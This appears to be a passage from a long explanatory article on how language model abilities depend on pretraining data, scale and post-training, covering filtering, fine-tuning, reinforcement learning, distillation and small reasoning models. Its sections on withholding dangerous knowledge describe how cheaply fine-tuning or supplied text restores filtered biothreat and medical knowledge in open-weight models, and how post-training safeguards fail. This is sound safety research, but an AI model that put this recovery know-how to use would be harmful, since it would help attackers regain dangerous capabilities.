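Nobody trained anything for 7,000 times as long. Rathi and Radford first plotted how the loss on medical text falls as unfiltered models get more training computation. Then they measured the filtered model's loss on the same text and read off the curve how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. The slowdown is

slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

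On medical text, the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. (The paper's appendix gives the inverse of this ratio.) When model size and data grow in proportion, as they did here, computation rises with the square of the number of parameters. The equivalent unfiltered model would therefore have about 22 million parameters. For a model trained with document filtering, the equivalent would have about 330 million.

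Even a very large slowdown corresponds to a much smaller change in loss, because loss falls slowly with computation. If medical loss followed Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 56 percent higher, and a slowdown of 30 a loss about 19 percent higher. But 56 percent is still a large gap, and it showed in tests. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of them listed bullying, peer pressure and social media when asked how adults usually get botulism. There was no noticeable decline in subjects outside biology and medicine.

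Filtering became more effective as the models grew. Larger models trained on filtered text still improved at medicine, but more slowly than unfiltered ones, so the gap widened. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues found the same trend in networks that learn from protein sequences instead of text (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36 percent as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones. On other proteins, they gained 99 percent as much. Larger filtered models could thus get about a third of the usual improvement by learning from related data, and no increase in size within that range made up for the rest.

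#### A blunt instrument

Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument". Their classifier identifies text about medicine, whereas an ideal filter would remove exactly the text that produces the unwanted ability. The classifier can therefore miss influential tokens that don't look medical, and it removes harmless ones that do. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' ability in biology. More aggressive filtering removed more medical ability but also made the models worse at everything else.

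When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Filtering was also about a tenth as effective when they started it 40 percent of the way through training instead of at the beginning, so an engineer who adds it midway loses much of the benefit.

Broad filtering also removes useful data. Developers commonly filter text for quality, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that language models can do best without any quality filter.

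### Withholding dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 percent of pretraining documents. They tested the models on public biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their scores in unrelated subjects did not drop.

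This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps, on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

However, when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a biology paper and use it. A model with a search tool could therefore recover much of the filtered information, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could too.

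The researchers also tried to teach the models false information about the subject by mixing documents rewritten to be wrong into the last part of pretraining. This often raised the filtered models' scores, though one might expect it to lower them. They suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with the field's vocabulary to exploit patterns in the questions.

#### How cheaply fine-tuning restores the knowledge

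Training on 300 million tokens takes little computation. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be harder, since the proxy questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make. For the protein models, Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all the lost performance for at most about $80.

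Filtered knowledge came back even faster in *DETER* (2026), where Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training text of a model with 1.03 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, then brought its loss on such papers down to that of the unfiltered model. This fast recovery probably has more to do with using loss as the measure than with filtering. A network may predict medical prose much better once it has learned the vocabulary and style, but it can recover the obscure facts that O'Brien and colleagues tested only if the new text contains them.

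Glarou and Jaggi made the subject harder to recover by training against it as well as removing it. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that increased the loss on some of the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to recover, 20 times as many as after removal alone, and its general performance changed little. In models a ninth of that size, the same kind of suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed. Even 2.1 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the largest model's pretraining data.

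Another approach trains on all the data but confines the sensitive knowledge to certain weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes one such method, meant to limit access to dangerous knowledge while keeping it available to trusted users. AE Studio, which did the research with Anthropic, reports that deleting weights after a single training run can produce several versions of a model, each without certain abilities. The researchers have tested the method on models with up to 5 billion parameters, but not yet on any in commercial use.

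### Keeping an ability through training

Adding training text sometimes produces an ability. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a larger share of exam questions in the training mixture made success more likely. But a model can also learn a rule and then lose it while the examples it learned the rule from are still in the data.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained small transformers with 11.5 million parameters and tested whether they used the right pronoun after a name. After "Sue cried because", for example, the network should give "she" a higher probability than "he". In a network trained on web text, accuracy on such cases reached 94 percent by step 925 but fell close to zero by step 3,500, a drop the average loss did not reveal. A simpler pattern, that "he" is the more common word in web text, had displaced the rule. The network still correctly predicted "he" after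 "Tom cried because", so it had not forgotten the construction.

The best predictor of whether a rule survived was how often the training text showed it overriding the competing pattern. The pronoun rule survived in all nine runs on a collection of simple children's stories, where such examples were common, and in none of nine runs on web text.

Li and Sreedhar then edited the stories, changing "she" to "he" after girls' names. When they changed every such example, none of the three runs produced a model that followed the rule. They also edited examples of a second rule, the use of "an" before a vowel, by changing some of the correct uses to "a".

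| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Correct examples for each wrong one | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 67% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Adding new examples of the pronoun rule to the web text did not restore the rule in any run, even at up to three times the density that had sustained it in the stories. Concentrating the examples in the period before the rule usually collapsed also failed. One network kept the rule while the extra examples lasted but lost it when they stopped. This was a demanding test because the added examples used different names from those in the evaluation, so a network could benefit only by learning the general rule.

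The evidence for the asymmetry comes from one rule in very small networks, and Li and Sreedhar's theory of how many examples a rule needs to survive made wrong predictions. Network size may also matter. In the public Pythia models, the same rule appeared early and then collapsed in the smaller models, but not in those with 410 million parameters or more. All of these models trained on the same text, so whether the ability lasted depended on the size of the model.

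### The order of the data

Engineers can also change when a network sees each kind of example. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks. The network had to infer from four worked examples in each prompt whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a string. When both tasks were equally common throughout training, only 22 of 100 random seeds produced a network that could handle new strings, and the others mostly memorised the training examples. When one task made up 90 percent of the early examples and its share fell gradually to half, all 100 succeeded.

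The starting mixture also affected how precisely engineers could change the network later. Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one task and keep doing the other. Those trained on the equal mixture began refusing both, while the others mostly refused only the intended one. The researchers found that the results differed because equal training had routed both tasks through the same attention layer, while unequal training had put them in partly separate components, so changing one disturbed the other less.

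The schedule changed the total mixture as well as the order, since the favoured task made up about 70 percent of examples over the whole run. The networks were also tiny. But the result gives engineers a control that wouldn't appear in a list of the training documents and doesn't require a larger network.

In real language models, when a model sees training data affects how long it keeps the resulting ability. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on one subject, such as music, and then fine-tuned them on another, such as chemistry. In some runs, they had already mixed some of the music text into pretraining. When training on music continued until it stopped helping, this early exposure barely changed the music score immediately afterwards, but the models that had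 it forgot less during the chemistry training. When the total amount of music text was fixed, moving more of it into pretraining lowered the music score before the chemistry training and raised it afterwards. Two models can therefore perform equally well on a task at release but differ in how much of the ability remains after a customer fine-tunes them.

### Whether withholding is easier than producing

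In these experiments, preventing an ability by withholding knowledge was more dependable than producing one. Filtering worked at every size Rathi and Radford tried, and the engineers only had to recognise medical text, not understand how a network diagnoses an illness. A network needs enough examples, enough room in its weights, and a training run that finds the pattern to gain an ability, so the lack of any one of these can block it.

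The filtering experiments also show that training data can add an ability. The unfiltered models were the same size as the filtered ones and had the same amount of training, but they learned medicine because their data included medical text. For broad factual knowledge, engineers can add a subject about as reliably as they can remove it. It is harder to produce a particular skill, such as finding the flaw in an unfamiliar program, when nobody knows which text would teach it.

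Withholding a skill is difficult for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a small part of the training text contains it, and they doubt it works for general tendencies such as toxicity. Li and Sreedhar cite some direct evidence from grammar. In earlier experiments, networks learned a grammatical construction from related sentences even after researchers removed every direct example of it. Li and Sreedhar's own edits destroyed rules by adding contradictory examples to the text, which is a stronger intervention than removing examples. An engineer who wanted a model that couldn't plan, for example, would have no particular set of documents to delete.

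Even for facts, the results may not hold for the largest models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a handful in its prompt, making filtering less effective again beyond some size. The language models in these filtering experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters, too few to show whether this happens.

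## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add to a pretrained model

An engineer who can't change the pretraining data can still post-train the finished model without changing its number of parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program decides which of the model's attempts to reward. Developers would seldom need a larger model if these methods could add any missing ability, but if they only elicit abilities that pretraining produced, the pretrained model's size and data still limit what it can do.

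### The exploration barrier

Reinforcement learning cannot reward a success that never happens. For each problem, the model typically makes a group of attempts, and each attempt scores 1 if the check accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO, a widely used method, then gives each attempt the weight

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is the attempt's score, r̄ is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its weight is about +3.9 and each failure's weight is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, r and r̄ are both zero, and so is every weight. (The method adds a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the rewards for such a problem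 teach the model nothing.

The chance that a group contains a success follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of several training runs succeeds.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 100 |
| 10% | 81% | 10 |

Each rewarded success makes the next one more likely, so training speeds up as successes accumulate, but at a success rate of 0.1 percent it may hardly start. One way a larger model makes an ability trainable is by succeeding more often at the start. If a larger network solves a kind of problem 1 percent of the time and a smaller one 0.1 percent, about nine times as many of the larger network's groups of 16 attempts contain a success. The smaller network may have enough parameters for the ability and still never succeed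 often enough to learn it. Giving it 160 attempts per problem would make up the difference but take ten times the computation.

Reinforcement learning can fail when the starting model rarely or never solves the task. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved. All four ended at zero, although two trained for about five times as long as the others. Where the starting model succeeded about 20 percent of the time, every method worked. *POPE* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to solve only about 6 percent of a set of hard problems. Standard ways of making its attempts more varied did little better.

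In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model with 14 billion parameters trained on about 280 real software bugs, and its average reward had not improved after 146 steps. Only about 5 percent of its attempts passed any test. The small number of bugs probably made learning harder, as did giving the reward only at the end of each attempt, with no indication of which of about ten commands had helped.

The Chinese company DeepSeek met a size barrier in developing its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reinforcement learning produced no meaningful gains on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, in models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. It worked at 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion, and the developers recommend starting with a sufficiently large model. But they also report success with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. After about 10,000 steps of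 reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 exam, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Size was therefore not the only factor, and the specialised model's pretraining probably gave it enough early successes to learn from.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared a model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 50 billion tokens, with two others. One had 4 billion parameters and the same data, and the other had 1 billion parameters and 10 billion more tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning. The larger model was better at competition mathematics before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not gain more from the reinforcement learning. The small model with the extra data did gain substantially more. More attempts per problem did not change the final result.

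Pretraining also makes the results of reinforcement learning fairly predictable. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a model's pretraining loss was a good predictor of how many puzzles it would solve. So the link between loss and ability that forecasters rely on before post-training also held afterward, at least in chess. Longer-pretrained versions of a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model also learned faster during reinforcement learning.

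### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

To tell whether reinforcement learning has added an ability or only made rare correct answers common, researchers give the trained model and its base model (the version before reinforcement learning) many attempts at each problem. They compare the two models' pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one try, but that the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one science and mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this.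 The researchers read a base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 5 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. Given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If reinforcement learning then raises A to 60 percent and lowers B to zero, the average score on one attempt rises from 3.5 to 30 percent, but the number of problems the model can solve in 256 attempts falls from two to one.

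A model that rarely succeeds is more useful to people who can check many attempts. A programmer with an automatic test can run 200 attempts and keep one that passes, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine gets one answer. For that person, a rise in the success rate from 5 to 60 percent matters as much as a new ability would, even if the base model could already produce the right answer.

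Later work disputes the claim that reinforcement learning stays within the base model's reach. Bansal and colleagues applied it directly to pretrained models and improved their scores with both one try and 32 tries. They reproduced Yue and colleagues' pattern only when supervised fine-tuning came first, and suggest that fine-tuning on single examples had narrowed the range of answers the model would try. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had also gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Those models were also larger, with at least 7 billion parameters compared with 1 billion in Bansal and colleagues' work, and were tested with far more than 32 tries.

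*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that a fair number of the problems the base model failed in all 256 tries became solvable during training. The overall score in 256 tries can fall despite these gains when training continues on problems the model already solves. But 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a true success rate of 0.2 percent fails 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time, and over a long training run it would still produce a few successes to learn from.

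Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes which outputs a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present at the end. Those features could still correspond to behaviour that the base model already showed, though very rarely.

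The chess experiments are a cleaner test because the researchers could check every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to play correct moves it had almost never played before, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. For the larger chess models, the share of puzzles solved within 16 tries stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning, but more pretraining often raised it.

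The clearest extension of what a base model can solve relied on outside help. Cai and colleagues first identified the problems a model could not solve in 256 tries. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems close to the edge of its ability, then returned to ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved in 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. A few of the teacher's solutions were enough to make reinforcement learning possible on problems that had previously given no reward signal.

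### Random changes to the weights

If pretraining has already produced an ability, a small change to the weights might be enough to bring it out. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made such changes at random. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, added a little random noise to every weight, and tested the altered models on reasoning tasks, without any gradient descent. They define solution density as

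δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where θ is the list of pretrained weights, ε is the random noise, s is the score on a task, and m is the improvement asked for. In words, it is the chance that a random change raises the score by at least m.

The density of helpful changes rose steadily with model size. Almost every change harmed the smallest models, while the largest had many better versions close by. If one change in 100 helps, 5,000 random guesses will include about 50 helpful ones, but if one in a million helps, they have only a 0.5 percent chance of including any. Changes that improved a model's mathematics often worsened its chemistry, and this specialisation also increased with size.

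RandOpt, a training method from Gan and Isola, makes up to 5,000 altered copies of a model, scores each on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50, and has them vote on each new question. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation. The comparison somewhat favours RandOpt, because the models trained by standard methods usually answered once instead of voting, and they improved when they voted too. RandOpt did not improve a 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 or models without pretraining, and its gains grew quickly from about 1.5 billion parameters.

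Part of the improvement came from formatting answers correctly. RandOpt brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 86.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Of that score, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had answered correctly but in a format the marking program rejected, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. A model can therefore seem to gain a lot of mathematical ability when much of what it learned was how to format its answers.

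Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and showed that they don't require changing the weights. They left the model frozen and added random noise to its outputs. Each of 1,000 variants had its own fixed noise, which slightly favored some tokens over others, and a vote among the best 50 variants decided the answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 63.3 to 81.3 percent. Changing the weights reached 74.7 percent with the same number of variants and 80.7 percent with five times as many. Sampling 50 answers from the unmodified model and taking a vote reached 77.7 percent.

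The two methods differ less overall than they do on MATH-500. With 5,000 variants each, they were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better on three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers, selection on a few examples, and voting. Selection mattered more in weaker models because many of the unselected answers were bad.

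A frozen model's weights don't change, so they must already have supported whatever these procedures recovered. For the tasks tested, this is strong evidence that the procedures elicited existing abilities. It doesn't explain why the density of useful variants rises with model size. Dufour and colleagues tested language only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and their results don't rule out that larger models have useful variants close by that adding noise to the output would not reveal. The simplest explanation for the rise may be that a larger model is more often nearly right, so more kinds of small change will produce a correct answer.

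### One vector per layer, or 13 numbers

Ordinary fine-tuning can also turn out to be a very simple change. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, examined LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. If z(x) is the signal that reaches a matrix for input x, μ is the average of that signal over many inputs, and ΔW is the correction, then LoRA adds

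ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, and the second varies with the input. The researchers trained LoRA on 17 tasks, mostly classification and question answering, in 18 models. When they kept only the constant part, the models retained 85 percent of the gain on average.

Gröger and colleagues also trained only one constant vector per layer, which they added to the signal whatever the input was. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 74.6 percent, against 74.5 percent for LoRA and 62.0 percent for the pretrained models alone. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the vectors came to about 40,000 numbers, while LoRA trained 9.2 million. Because the vectors are the same for every input, any difference between the model's answers to two questions must come from the frozen network. The researchers conclude that the network already had the expertise and only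 needed a push towards using it.

The researchers also tested two made-up rules that the models could not already know, a letter cipher and a table of randomly paired words. The constant part of LoRA's correction kept 74 percent of the gain on these rules, compared with 92 percent on tasks that apply a familiar rule, such as repeating the last word of the input, and 88 percent for traits such as answering in a given language. One would expect a lower share if the rules were new, but 74 percent is still most of the gain. A constant vector trained directly on these rules did as well as LoRA, so such vectors can store a small table and not only bring out an existing skill. The result therefore supports the elicitation view for the 17 tasks but does not prove that a constant vector never adds anything new.

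Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method trains a few parameters, multiplies them by fixed random matrices, and spreads the result over all the layers. Reinforcement learning on 13 of these parameters raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score, which fits the finding that helpful changes are more common near the weights of larger models.

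Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, about enough to store 23 founding years at 9 bits each. A general method for school mathematics would not fit in that space, so the model must already have had one. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

The size of the gain is less certain, because another set of results in the same paper gives a GSM8K score of 88.2 percent before this training, which would make the improvement less than 4 points. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. Averaged over GSM8K and five other mathematics tests, the score was 40.3 percent without training, 50.1 percent with 13 trained parameters, 53.2 percent with 196, and 55.2 percent when all 7.6 billion parameters could change. The researchers tested only mathematics, and they note that Qwen's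 pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters for the same result.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at this scale, reaching only 83 percent with 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues attribute this to its having to fit every word of the example solutions, including wording irrelevant to correctness, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning is therefore efficient for selecting among things a model can already do, but slow for teaching it something it doesn't know.

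### What post-training can supply at a fixed size

Post-training reliably makes a rare success common, and the random-noise and 13-number experiments suggest that this often takes very little. Combining known skills in a new way is harder. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small language models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit. The models then had to carry out sequences of two to four operations that mixed both, and were rewarded only if every step was right. The table gives the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

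| What the model practised before reinforcement learning | Solved at least once in 64 tries | One-try success before | One-try success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus 100 mixed sequences | 18% | 6.4% | 45% |
| Both, plus 300 mixed sequences | 89% | 75% | 99% |

The model in the second row could carry out each operation perfectly but never combined them, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. A hundred examples were enough to change that. Another model, with 1 billion parameters, also failed every test problem after learning the operations separately, but it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 48 percent.

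Two networks of the same size thus end up with very different abilities because one saw 100 more short examples. This result comes about as close to refuting the strong form of the claim about scale as the multiplication experiments did. It does not refute the weak form, since Qu had to know how to solve the task to provide the examples. Natural problems rarely divide cleanly into two operations, and Qu points out that testing skills separately can mislead, since some models used the second operation correctly inside sequences but failed nearly every test of it alone.

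Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to teaching a model new facts. If a model has learned only that a bridge opened in one of 500 possible years and picks evenly among them, each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of being right, and a group of 16 attempts has about a 3 percent chance of including a right answer. A training sentence that states the year supplies all of the roughly 9 bits needed to identify it. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore add facts, up to the model's capacity, as when attackers used text to restore the biology knowledge that developers had filtered out. Reinforcement learning can still help a model use facts it has stored. DeepSeek's base model correctly answered 20.1 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and the version trained by reinforcement learning alone answered 30.3 percent. Better recall probably accounts for much of this gain, since the trained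 model reasons before it answers, and thinking also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the same test.

Broad competence in a subject seems to need pretraining. Gröger and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, fine-tuning already raised accuracy on text classification from 57 to 86 percent. On science questions, specialist subjects and sentence completion, the fine-tuned model did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining had passed 105 billion tokens. Every version had the same number of parameters, so the early ones did worse because they had less pretraining. Fine-tuning on a few thousand task examples could not make up for this, though a much longer run on broad text might, since it would amount to more pretraining.

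The remaining abilities are those for which the model never succeeds and nobody can write out solutions. Changing the post-training method did not help in the zero-reward experiments, and it is hard to see how it could without some partial signal to follow. If a stronger model already has the ability, though, engineers can train a smaller one on its solutions, which is called distillation. DeepSeek tried both reinforcement learning and distillation on a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME exam, while distillation from R1 brought it to 72.6 percent. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems a model could solve given many tries. Distillation can give a small model the ability without making it larger, but somebody must first have trained the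 stronger model, which in DeepSeek's case had 671 billion parameters.

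## Small models that match large ones, and where their abilities came from

In June 2026 the Chinese company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. Its technical report, *VibeThinker-3B*, gives a score of 94.3 percent on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition exam. DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, scores 94.2 percent. This is among the strongest evidence that a small network can have a demanding ability, but scale also includes data and computation, and Sina did not supply all of those itself.

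### How Sina trained the model

Sina's engineers did no pretraining. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which Alibaba had already pretrained, and put it through five stages of post-training.

1. They collected problems with checkable answers, generated variations on them, and had stronger "teacher" models solve each one several times. For the new problems, the teachers' most common answer counted as the right one. The engineers discarded solutions with wrong answers or failing code, then fine-tuned the model on the rest, often with several different solutions to the same problem.
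2. They fine-tuned it again on hard cases only. These were solutions at least 5,000 tokens long, to problems that an earlier Sina model with 1.5 billion parameters had failed at least six times in eight.
3. They applied reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, first on mathematics, then on code, then on science.
4. They gathered correct solutions from the versions saved after each of those subjects and fine-tuned a single model on them, favouring solutions it still found improbable.
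5. They used reinforcement learning once more, to make the model follow instructions about format and content.

Before the third stage, the engineers removed problems that the model always or never solved. They gave each remaining problem a weight

w = exp(−γD)

where γ is a positive constant and D measures how far the share of successful attempts is from one half. D is 0 when half the attempts succeed and 0.69 when all or none do, so training concentrates on problems the model can only sometimes solve. The first two stages had presumably made successes common enough for this to work, which would have taken the model past the exploration barrier.

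### What the scores show

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0 | 28.7 | 29.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
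| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

SmolLM3 has as many parameters as VibeThinker-3B but scores less than half as much on AIME, which shows that parameter count alone determines little about this ability. The comparison does not refute the strong form of the claim about scale, because the two models differ in data and computation as well as method.

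The tie with the largest models depends partly on the choice of test. AIME 2026 has 30 problems, so GLM-5's lead of 1.5 points is less than half a problem. The gaps are wider on harder tests. VibeThinker-3B trails GLM-5 by 6 points on IMO-AnswerBench. On OJBench, a set of competition programming problems, it scores 38.6, against 48.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 55.0 for GLM-5. The large models in the table are also no longer the strongest available.

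The model probably didn't get this result by memorising test questions. Sina also tested it on 32 problems from LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, after its training had finished, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. The model wrote four programs for each problem, and 123 of the 128 passed every test on first submission, compared with 116 for Kimi K2.5 and all 128 for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

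Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, adds that Sina took the other models' benchmark scores from published reports and leaderboards and did not run every model under the same conditions. The technical report also has no experiments that isolate the contribution of each stage. Sina did not train VibeThinker-3B to use tools or work on software as an agent, so its programming scores are for short, self-contained problems.

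### The hypothesis about compressible reasoning

Sina's researchers explain the pattern with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. On this view, solving a checkable problem takes a few reusable operations, such as searching, testing constraints, correcting errors and combining steps, which fit into a compact core. Broad knowledge depends on coverage and takes many more parameters. This is close to the distinction between procedures and facts, and it seems to fit the model's score on GPQA Diamond, which was 12 points below DeepSeek V3.2's.

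The GPQA evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Qwen3.5-4B scores 76.2 on the same test, 6 points above VibeThinker-3B, with only a billion more parameters. Some of VibeThinker's deficit may therefore come from what Sina chose to train on, and larger models may owe some of their lead to better training as well as to more capacity to store facts.

### Learning from another model's solutions

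Falcon-H1R, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, owes most of its gain in reasoning to fine-tuning, according to Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) in *Falcon-H1R*. They first fine-tuned it on 3.1 million examples, many of them long worked solutions from other models, after which it scored 79.6 percent on the 2025 AIME exam. Reinforcement learning raised this to 83.1 percent, above the 71.0 percent of a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. They also found that 12 different solutions per problem worked better than 4 or 8, especially for hard problems, and that mixing solutions from several teacher models lowered the scores.

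In the simplest form of distillation, the student learns to predict the teacher's solutions token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. In another form, the student writes its own solutions, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. Alibaba used both, in that order, for its smaller Qwen3 models.

Distillation can succeed where reinforcement learning makes little progress because the student doesn't have to find successful solutions itself. A teacher that solves a problem half the time needs about two attempts to produce a success, while the student might need 10,000. Distillation also gives the student a target for each of several thousand tokens, while reinforcement learning gives it a single reward for the whole attempt.

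Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested whether distillation adds abilities or only brings out ones the model already has. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 45,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They gave it 224 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, spread over the original wording, paraphrases, translations, and versions with changed numbers and therefore different answers.

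| Model with 4 billion parameters | AIME problems solved at least once in 224 attempts | Problems solved in all three paraphrases, with 16 attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47% | 26% |
| After the researchers' distillation | 77% | 58% |
| Alibaba's released version, also distilled | 90% | 84% |

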